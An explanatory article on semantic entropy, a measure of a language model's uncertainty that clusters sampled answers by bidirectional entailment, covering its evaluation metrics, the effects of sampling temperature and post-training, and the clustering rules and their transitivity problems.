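# Semantic entropy: measuring a language model's uncertainty by grouping sampled answers by meaning

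## Why uncertainty should be measured over meanings

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Its main use is to flag questions on which the model is likely to make something up. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), at the University of Oxford, introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a revised version in *Nature*, with tests on newer models, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Understanding the idea takes a little probability theory, namely how a model assigns a probability to a string of text and what entropy measures.

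### String probabilities and entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though common words may have a token to themselves. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of these step probabilities:

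p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. Each further token multiplies this probability by at most 1, so a long answer can have a tiny probability even when nothing in it is doubtful.

Sampling an answer means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the model produces an end marker. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question when the only change is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws.

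Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy 0. If k outcomes are equally likely the entropy is ln k, the most that k outcomes can reach: 0.69 nats for two, 2.30 for ten. Applied to the exact strings a model may produce, the formula gives the predictive entropy, which the semantic-entropy literature also calls naive entropy. It is low when one string takes nearly all the probability and high when many strings are about equally likely.

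### Two distributions with the same string entropy

Predictive entropy is a natural measure of a model's uncertainty in many machine-learning tasks. In image classification, for example, the possible outputs exclude each other, so a picture in class 17 is not also in class 29. Sentences don't exclude each other in this way, because different sentences can express the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that answer the question "What is the capital of France?"

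| | Model with three meanings | Model with two meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over strings | 0.94 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 nats | 0.33 nats |

The entropy over strings is the same in both cases, 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 = 0.943, because the formula uses only the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. But the model that may answer "Rome" puts half its probability on wrong cities, while the other puts 0.9 on the right city and is uncertain mostly about phrasing. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" before computing the entropy removes the uncertainty about phrasing. This leaves a distribution of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, or about 0.33.

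The 0.62-nat difference comes entirely from phrasing. String entropy equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning, so it can never be lower than the entropy over meanings. In the Paris group, the two phrasings have shares of 5/9 and 4/9, which gives an entropy of 0.687. The group has 0.9 of the probability, so wording contributes 0.618 nats. Adding this to the meaning entropy of 0.325 gives the string entropy of 0.943.

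That excess distorts the ranking of questions by string entropy because it varies a great deal from question to question. A full-sentence answer can be reworded in many more ways than a bare name. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered several times, in different words, that refineries and power plants belong to the industrial sector of construction, and the naive measure wrongly marked the answer as a likely fabrication.

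Semantic entropy is the same formula applied to meaning clusters, that is, to groups of answers that mean the same. The probability of a cluster c is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it, and

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

where the sum runs over clusters instead of strings. Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so in practice the calculation works from a sample, in three steps:

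1. Sample several answers to the question from the model. The *Nature* study used ten for its main tests.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Researchers have proposed several estimators for the last step. The simplest, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster as that cluster's probability. If nine of ten answers name Paris, however they are worded, and one names London, the entropy is again 0.33 nats.

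### Entailment as the test of sameness

Grouping answers by meaning requires a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues based theirs on entailment. Text A entails text B if an ordinary reader would infer B from A, which is a looser standard than formal proof. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but not the other way around. Two answers count as the same when each entails the other, which is called bidirectional entailment. The test includes the question, because the single word "Paris" isn't a claim on its own.

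A natural language inference (NLI) model can apply this test automatically by classifying a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the other two). The NLI model in the 2023 work was trained on MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. In one pair, the statement that a controller received a third transmission from American 11 at 8:34 entails that the controller got a third transmission. The second statement doesn't entail the first, because it gives no time. When additional annotators relabelled some of the pairs, individual labels matched the majority label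 88.7% of the time, so people sometimes disagree about how two sentences are related.

A general-purpose language model, prompted with the question and both answers, can do the same job. The term entailment judge covers both kinds of model.

### Confabulation

People use "hallucination" for almost any false output of a language model. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to one kind, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though its instructions are identical.

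If the sampled answers to that question split evenly between two meanings, semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of which answer the user receives. The score therefore describes how uncertain a particular model is about the question as a whole. A high score means the model could easily have given an answer with a different meaning, though the one it gave may still be right.

The definition leaves out errors with other causes. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, produce false statements because training rewarded them, or make systematic reasoning errors. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these mechanisms differ from confabulation even when the resulting errors look similar, and that their method does not address them. Ten identical answers form one cluster with entropy 0, whether they are right or wrong. The research group's plain-language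 account, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, says only that a low score lets a user be moderately confident of having ruled out a "careless error".

### Measuring how well the score works

Two metrics recur in the experiments. The table illustrates both with five invented questions, listed from lowest to highest semantic entropy.

| Question | Semantic entropy (nats) | Model's answer | Accuracy if the model answers only down to this row |
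|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.33 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| C | 0.50 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| D | 0.69 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| E | 0.94 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Here the two wrong answers, C and E, and the three right ones, A, B and D, make six pairs. E scores above all three right answers, while C scores above A and B but below D. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Perfect ordering gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

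AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, measures what a user gains when a system refuses the questions with the highest uncertainty scores. It is the average accuracy on the remaining questions as the system refuses more of them. In the example, AURAC is the average of the last column, 0.80. A perfect ranking of the same five answers would give 0.87, and refusing at random would give about 0.60.

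Those bounds depend on the model's accuracy, so AURAC is hard to compare across models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model that gets nearly all its answers right will have a high AURAC however poor the uncertainty score is. AUROC is less sensitive to the model's overall accuracy, but it doesn't measure how many of the flagged answers are wrong.

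### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy is poor at detecting errors that a model repeats across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using four models and two question sets. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent when every sample meant the same as the model's default wrong answer. Semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is close to or worse than guessing.

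That collapse follows partly from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if all its samples agree, so its entropy must be near zero, and any correct answer with a little variation will look more suspect. More informatively, Tan and colleagues found that across model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. The errors that semantic entropy misses therefore make up a larger share of all mistakes in larger models.

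Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions chosen to elicit popular misconceptions, support the same conclusion, though here the errors were not sorted beforehand. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers varied more in meaning, but not enough to separate them well from right ones. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case, since its questions target beliefs a model can absorb from human writing and repeat.

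When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, disagreement among its samples may reveal fewer of the remaining errors, because wrong answers match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same learned parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, and the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 0.37 to 0.14. Althoubi compared final answers by exact match and did not test meaning clusters, so this evidence bears only indirectly on semantic entropy.

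### What the score can support

Farquhar and colleagues write that a system can respond to a high score by refusing to answer, warning the user, or getting help from a search engine or a document store. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) discusses semantic entropy among the measures for deciding when a model needs more context, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) examines it as a signal for escalating a question. OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a single plain answer, including the extra samples and the comparisons between them.

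All these uses need only a ranking and a cut-off, so the score doesn't have to be a probability of error, and it isn't one. Its scale depends on the estimator. With ten samples, the discrete version cannot exceed 2.30 nats, whereas Huang and colleagues observed values above 100 with a version based on token probabilities. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides the discrete score by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts it between 0 and 1, but a value of 0.3 still doesn't mean a 30% risk of error. Huang and colleagues propose the weaker requirement that higher uncertainty should go with lower quality on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) points out that agreement between samples doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can agree with itself completely and be wrong in every sample. Semantic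 entropy can still meet the weaker requirement across a set of questions.

Shares of sampled meanings behave like probabilities under some conditions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether, for instance, the most common meaning was correct about 70% of the time when it made up 70% of the samples. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, the match was good when answers were a word or a sentence long. It became unreliable when the models reasoned step by step first, and in models further trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use. To get an error rate from semantic entropy, an operator therefore has to check answers at different levels of the score, on questions like those the system will face.

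## Drawing the answers: temperature, decoding and diversity

How much sampled answers vary depends on the operator's sampling settings as well as on the model, so the same model can look certain about a question under some settings and uncertain under others.

### What the settings do to the probabilities

Behind each token's probability is a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written τ, divides the scores first:

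p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely token and one above 1 flattens the distribution, but the tokens' ranking by probability never changes.

Two further settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-K sampling keeps the K most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least P, so it keeps few tokens when one is much more likely than the rest and many when the probability is spread out. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

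The table applies these settings to an invented question with three possible one-token answers, A, B and C, which all differ in meaning.

| Setting | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples all give A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | over 99% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 3% |
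| Temperature 1, nucleus 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 7% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.01 | 0.2% |

At temperature 0.5, about a third of all batches of ten would show no disagreement, even though the model's unaltered probabilities give B or C 30% of the time. Because a low temperature hides alternatives, a cut-off chosen at one temperature can't be relied on at another.

High temperatures cause errors on questions the model would otherwise get right. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them absurd at any given point, and a high temperature flattens the distribution enough to give the absurd ones a noticeable combined probability. One absurd token can derail the rest of the answer, because the model continues from whatever it has already written. These errors reduce the difference between easy and hard questions that the score relies on.

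### The temperature experiments

Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage. They measured diversity by how little the wording of the sampled answers overlapped. As the temperature rose, the answers became more diverse but less correct on average. Semantic entropy had its highest AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5 on both datasets. Earlier work on string entropy had sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which, according to their results, makes that measure perform worse too.

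At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalised string entropy outperformed semantic entropy. To find out why, Kuhn and colleagues checked by hand 100 of the NLI model's judgements of whether answers sampled at temperature 1.5 had the same meaning. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The judgements, which determine how answers are grouped, were right only 61% of the time, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

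Multinomial beam sampling develops several partial answers in parallel and concentrates on the most likely ones. Using it reduced diversity from 0.490 to 0.258 and AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735.

The *Nature* study instead used temperature 1, nucleus sampling with P = 0.9, and top-K sampling with K = 50. Farquhar and colleagues report that the method did not seem particularly sensitive to such details. Two differences between the studies help reconcile this with the earlier result. Nucleus and top-K sampling remove the unlikely tokens that do most of the harm at high temperatures, and the newer study used chat and instruction-tuned models, while the older one used OPT, a family trained only to predict text. The insensitivity applies within a sensible range of settings, which doesn't include temperature 1.5 without a cut-off.

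### Why the graded answer is a separate one

To test an uncertainty score, researchers need one answer per question to grade as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues sampled this answer separately at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer. Kuhn and colleagues generated theirs using beam search with five beams.

Grading one of the diverse samples instead would add noise. Suppose A is the correct answer in the table above. At temperature 1, a randomly drawn answer would be wrong 30% of the time, so the same question with the same entropy would sometimes count as a success and sometimes as a failure. A separate answer also lets an experimenter change the sampling temperature without changing which questions count as right, and it is closer to what a deployed system would normally show its user.

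A drawback of this arrangement is that the separate answer may not belong to the largest meaning cluster. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) call the arrangement ad hoc in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. When they chose the final answer from the distribution over meanings instead, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better.

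Lamb and colleagues mainly criticise setting the temperature by convention. They found that fixed settings such as 0.5 put too much confidence in the leading meaning in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a single temperature for each model on a set of questions with known answers, for example by choosing the value that made the reference answers most probable. This improved both the match between confidence and accuracy and the ranking by semantic entropy. It also worked better than more elaborate corrections, including one that learns a different temperature for every token position. They argue that these corrections overfit to filler words. Fitting a temperature requires reference answers and access to the model's token scores, so it loses some of the appeal of semantic entropy, which otherwise needs no labelled data.

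### Steering samples towards other meanings

Even at a good temperature, plain sampling finds an alternative meaning only by luck, and many of the ten answers may be near-duplicates. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, search for alternatives deliberately. Their method, SDLG, replaces one token of an initial answer and lets the model write the rest again. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", changing "proposed" to "introduced" leaves the meaning alone, while changing "Einstein" to "Schweitzer" does not. The difficulty is finding the second kind of change automatically:

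1. The language model writes an initial answer.
2. An NLI model receives this answer as both halves of a pair, and so predicts entailment. The software computes a loss L that measures how far this prediction is from "contradiction". It then computes the gradient of L for each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. The gradient gives the direction in which a change to the vector would raise the loss fastest.
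3. Every possible replacement of a token i by a token j gets three scores. The attribution score, the length of the embedding multiplied element by element with its gradient, estimates how much token i matters to the meaning. The substitution score is the cosine similarity between the gradient and zᵢ − zⱼ, where z now stands for an embedding. It is high when swapping i for j lowers the loss, which pushes the NLI model towards "contradiction". The importance score is the probability that the language model itself gives to token j at that point, and it keeps out absurd replacements.
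4. The software averages the three scores and ranks all the replacements.
5. For each new answer it takes the next replacement on the list, keeps the text before that point, inserts the new token, and has the language model complete the answer.

Counting these answers as if they were ordinary samples would badly overstate the uncertainty. Ten answers steered into ten meanings would give 2.30 nats even on a question that the model almost always answers the same way. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects for this by weighting each answer y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure. The estimated probability of a meaning cluster c is then

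p(c | x) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(yⁿ | x) / q(yⁿ | x), summed over the answers yⁿ that fall in c

In SDLG, the model generates everything except the inserted token in the usual way, so the two probabilities differ only by that token's factor, and the weight reduces to the probability that the model would have chosen the token itself. If that probability is 0.04, the answer counts as 0.04 of a sample. The derivation assumes that, given the text up to the replaced token, the procedure was certain to pick that position. Aichberger and colleagues call this a strong assumption that needs further investigation.

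They compared SDLG with plain sampling on OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, with ten answers per question. Because they also dispute the 2023 work's entropy formula, the fair comparison uses their formula for both methods. On TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences, SDLG raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 depending on the model, and from 0.864 to 0.927 for the largest. The gain was under 0.01 on TriviaQA and practically none on CoQA. These gains are over plain sampling at its best temperature, which was found by a search that SDLG doesn't need.

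The CoQA result suggests that finding more meanings doesn't guarantee a better ranking of questions, since SDLG found 74% more meaning clusters there than plain sampling after ten answers. The model may give the extra clusters little probability, in which case the weights rightly reduce their influence. SDLG still used 15% to 33% less computation across the three datasets, because it reuses the text before each replaced token.

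SDLG steers away only from the initial answer, so two later answers can still duplicate each other. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, steer away from every earlier answer, while the new one is still being written. At each step they lower a candidate token's log-probability by a penalty:

log q(yₜ | y₍<t₎) = log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎) − λ max E(y₍≤t₎, s), up to rescaling

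Here s ranges over the answers already drawn, E is the average of the NLI model's entailment probabilities in the two directions, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Ordinary NLI models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho briefly retrained one on truncated text, adjusting about 0.3% of its parameters. Importance weights again undo the bias from steering. The table gives their AUROC results for LLaMA 3 8B-Instruct with 16 answers per question. AmbigQA questions often have several valid answers.

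| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | SDLG | Park and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The results varied by 0.02 to 0.08 between subsets of 200 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. The SDLG results come from a reimplementation that Park and Cho themselves suspect weakened the method. The clearest pattern is that steering by meaning is safer than raising the temperature, which improved results on CoQA but made them much worse on AmbigQA. Steering is slower, though, because each answer has to wait for the previous ones, whereas plain samples can all be generated at once.

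*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) describes another sampler, which pushes groups of answers apart in an embedding space. Its tests measure the quality of the best answer among many candidates, so they don't show whether the sampler improves uncertainty estimates.

### Post-training can narrow the samples

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then apply reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. If this training concentrates probability on one response, the samples will agree even if that response is false.

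*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found such an effect on TruthfulQA. For 40% of 790 questions, ten answers sampled at temperature 1 from a post-trained model all fell into a single group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities still carried some information there, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the share of single-group questions only to 38%, while lowering it to 0.3 raised the share to 62%.

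Comparisons between training stages link the effect to post-training, but its size varies widely. For Qwen3-14B, the single-group share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the instruction-tuned model. The share rose less in a chain of models built on Mistral-7B, from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% in Tulu 3, whose training combined DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Liu concludes that DPO causes the effect and that the training recipe determines its severity. The claim about the recipe has better support than the claim about DPO, which rests on the rise of 2.5 percentage points after DPO in the Mistral models.

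These shares come from grouping answers by overlap in wording, which counts a reworded answer as a different one. Some of the contrast between base and tuned models may reflect more uniform phrasing, which semantic entropy ignores. Grouping by embeddings raised the 40% figure to 79%, so the agreement among the tuned model's answers is not an artefact of strict matching. When NLI models were used to compare answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51 on 200 of the questions, far below the 0.78 to 0.90 that Aichberger and colleagues report for plain sampling on the same benchmark. The gap can't be attributed to post-training alone, because their models were older as well as not post-trained, and they graded answers by similarity to reference answers, while Liu used a language model as the grader.

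*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It relates uncertainty per token to the distance in meaning between sampled outputs, and reports that fine-tuning nearly tripled the strength of this relationship. A tuned model's answers may therefore vary less overall, but with more of the remaining variation in meaning. That would make high semantic entropy more informative and low semantic entropy less informative.

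Steered sampling is of limited help with narrowed models. It can find an alternative that plain sampling missed, but the importance weights make the entropy estimate reflect the model's own probabilities. If post-training has moved nearly all the probability to one wrong answer, a correctly weighted estimate will be close to zero however many alternatives the sampler finds.

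## Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Before computing the entropy, the software has to sort the sampled answers into clusters by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm takes one answer at a time and compares it with a representative member of each existing cluster. The answer joins the first cluster where it and the representative entail each other. If there is no such cluster, it starts a new one.

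```
clusters = [ [first answer] ]

for each later answer a:
    for each cluster c, in the order the clusters were opened:
        r = the first answer in c        (the representative)
        forward  = judge(question + r, question + a)
        backward = judge(question + a, question + r)
        if forward and backward are both "entailment":
            add a to c
            go on to the next answer
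    if a has joined no cluster:
        open a new cluster containing only a
```

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses this procedure, applying the same two-way test to one representative per cluster. *Propaganda AI* (2025) swaps the inner and outer loops. It takes the first unclustered answer, looks for matches among all later unclustered answers, and then moves on to the next answer that remains unclustered. Both versions place an answer with the earliest representative it matches, so they produce the same clusters if the judge is consistent.

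### Attaching the question

The judge receives the question with the answers because a name alone makes no claim. As a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?", "Canberra" means the same as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues join the question to each answer, put a separator token between the two results, and give the whole string to the NLI model. They then swap the answers and repeat. When the judge is a prompted language model, Farquhar and colleagues write the question once, list the two answers below it, and ask whether the first semantically entails the second.

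NLI models can be sensitive to how the question is added to each answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes a system that put each answer into a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer". This lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, which raised the entropy. The paper attributes the problem to the template being unlike the NLI model's training data, and the system now leaves the template off by default. A simple check is to give the NLI model two copies of the same answer, which should always match.

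### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times. It says Canberra six times, Sydney twice, Melbourne once, and only "in New South Wales" once. The table shows how the algorithm processes these answers in the order the model gave them.

| Answer | Representatives compared | Result | Pair tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Canberra | none | opens a cluster | 0 |
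| 2. Canberra | Canberra | joins Canberra | 1 |
| 3. Sydney | Canberra | opens a cluster | 2 |
| 4. Canberra | Canberra | joins Canberra | 3 |
| 5. Melbourne | Canberra, Sydney | opens a cluster | 5 |
| 6. Canberra | Canberra | joins Canberra | 6 |
| 7. Sydney | Canberra, Sydney | joins Sydney | 8 |
| 8. Canberra | Canberra | joins Canberra | 9 |
| 9. Canberra | Canberra | joins Canberra | 10 |
| 10. In New South Wales | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | opens a cluster | 13 |

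The clusters have 6, 2, 1 and 1 members, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 1.09 nats. The last answer is not in the Sydney cluster because entailment holds in only one direction. If the capital is Sydney, it is in New South Wales, but a capital in New South Wales needn't be Sydney.

Each pair test takes two entailment calls, one per direction, so the 13 tests take 26 calls. Comparing every answer with every other would take 45 tests and 90 calls. The algorithm runs all 45 tests only when all ten answers differ in meaning, and it runs nine when all ten agree. Skipping the second call whenever the first result isn't entailment would reduce the 26 calls here to 20.

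The order of the answers affects the number of tests even when it doesn't affect the clusters. If the vague answer, Melbourne and the two Sydneys had come before all the Canberras, the same four clusters would have taken 29 tests, because every Canberra answer would first have been compared with the representatives of the three other clusters. The most common meaning tends to appear early in a random sample, which keeps the number of tests low.

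### Rules for a match

Requiring entailment in both directions, often called strict entailment, separates answers that differ only in detail. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* reports this problem with the same question about Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented facts about it that the shorter answers didn't entail, so the entropy was near its maximum. The paper's solution was to extract a short final answer from each sample before clustering. Other researchers have loosened the matching rule instead.

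To check claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule they call "non-defeating". Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They compared answers in that experiment with DeBERTa, an NLI model that missed somewhat more true matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. For sentence-length answers, they used GPT-3.5 with the strict rule.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, match two answers if the NLI model gives entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions, regardless of the probability of "neutral". *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* instead requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions, and does not vary this threshold.

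The rules can give different results for the same pair. Suppose an NLI model compares "1 October 1998" with "1998". From the full date to the year, it gives entailment a probability of 0.96, neutral 0.03 and contradiction 0.01. In the other direction, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05.

| Rule | Condition | Do the two answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | "entailment" is the most probable label both ways | no |
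| Non-defeating | at least one direction is entailment, neither is contradiction | yes |
| Lin and colleagues | entailment more probable than contradiction both ways | yes, since 0.96 > 0.01 and 0.10 > 0.05 |
| Fixed threshold | entailment probability above 0.5 both ways | no, since 0.10 < 0.5 |

The threshold of 0.5 is slightly stricter than the strict rule, because the most probable of three labels can have a probability below 0.5. The rule of Lin and colleagues can depend on very small probabilities. If the model had assigned 0.05 to entailment and 0.10 to contradiction from the year to the date, the two answers would no longer match, even though "neutral" would still have had a probability of 0.85.

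Whether a year and a full date should match depends on the question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) points out that missed matches can raise the entropy estimate. Looser rules miss fewer matches but risk merging answers that differ in meaning, which lowers the estimate. In the Australian example, the non-defeating rule would put "in New South Wales" in the Sydney cluster, giving clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers and reducing the entropy from 1.09 to 0.90 nats.

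### Transitivity and the order of the answers

Comparing a new answer with one representative of a cluster is enough only if matching is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Two-way entailment is transitive in principle. If A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then A entails C through B, and C entails A the same way. Any member can then represent its cluster, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the clusters. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty measures, identifies transitivity as the strongest assumption that any of them makes about how answers are related.

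The non-defeating rule is not transitive. Both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" entail "1998", so each matches the year, but the two dates contradict each other. The clusters therefore depend on which answer comes first.

| First answer | Clusters | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | all three together | 0 |
| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1998 and 1998; 3 March 1998 | 0.64 |
| 3 March 1998 | 3 March 1998 and 1998; 1 October 1998 | 0.64 |

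When "1998" comes first, the algorithm compares the two dates only with "1998", so it never detects that they conflict. In a random order this happens a third of the time, and the model then appears completely certain although it has given two incompatible dates. The strict rule keeps all three answers apart in every order, with an entropy of 1.10 nats.

Lin and colleagues' rule can fail in the same way, and so can fixed thresholds. For answers A, B and C, an NLI model might give an entailment probability of 0.6 in both directions between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.4 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.5, B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other.

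Even the strict rule is transitive only if the judge makes no mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes matches answers that aren't quite equivalent, so the clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They report no noticeable problem from inspecting outputs, but they give no measurement. Lin and colleagues likewise note that an NLI model's judgements aren't guaranteed to be transitive.

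*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) found that NLI models can fail to combine inferences correctly. It tested them on chains of sentences. For example, "Someone knows that a man is jumping off a low wall" entails "A man is jumping off a low wall." If the second sentence neither entails nor contradicts a third, the first shouldn't either. People were nearly perfect on chains of this kind, while the models did substantially worse than chance. The experiment used older models and artificial sentences, so it doesn't show how often such errors affect the grouping of sampled answers.

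Fixing the first representative can reduce the role of chance. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use the representative method to group computer programs. A language model judges whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. The first representative is always the program that the generating model writes when it picks its most likely token at every step. Producing the same outputs is a transitive relation, so the order of the remaining programs can affect the clusters only if the judge makes errors.

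### Alternatives to a single representative

Testing every pair of answers removes the dependence on order. *VISTA* (2026) links any two answers that entail each other and uses the connected components of the resulting network as clusters, so two answers share a cluster if a chain of links joins them. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with answers to questions about images, merges answers in the same way and adds a filter to keep contradictory answers apart.

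Using connected components makes the grouping transitive by merging each chain of linked answers into one cluster. With the non-defeating rule, the two dates would always share a cluster because both link to "1998". The entropy would be 0 whatever the order of the answers, which would hide the conflict between the dates.

Testing every pair also increases the effect of false matches. In the Australian example, a single false match among the 12 Canberra–Sydney pairs would merge the two clusters, lowering the entropy from 1.09 to 0.64 nats. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of a merger would be 46%. The representative method tests only two of those pairs, so its chance of at least one false match would be about 10%. One false match would misplace only one Sydney answer, giving an entropy of 0.94 nats.

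Connected components, however, handle missed matches better. If the judge failed to match the fourth answer with the first, the representative method would start a second Canberra cluster, and the entropy would rise to 1.36 nats. With connected components, the fourth answer would stay in the original cluster through its links to the other Canberra answers.

Several methods try to limit chaining:

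- *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, then breaks up large clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together.
- *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) compares a new answer with more than one member of a cluster and uses a probabilistic model to decide whether it joins or starts a new one.
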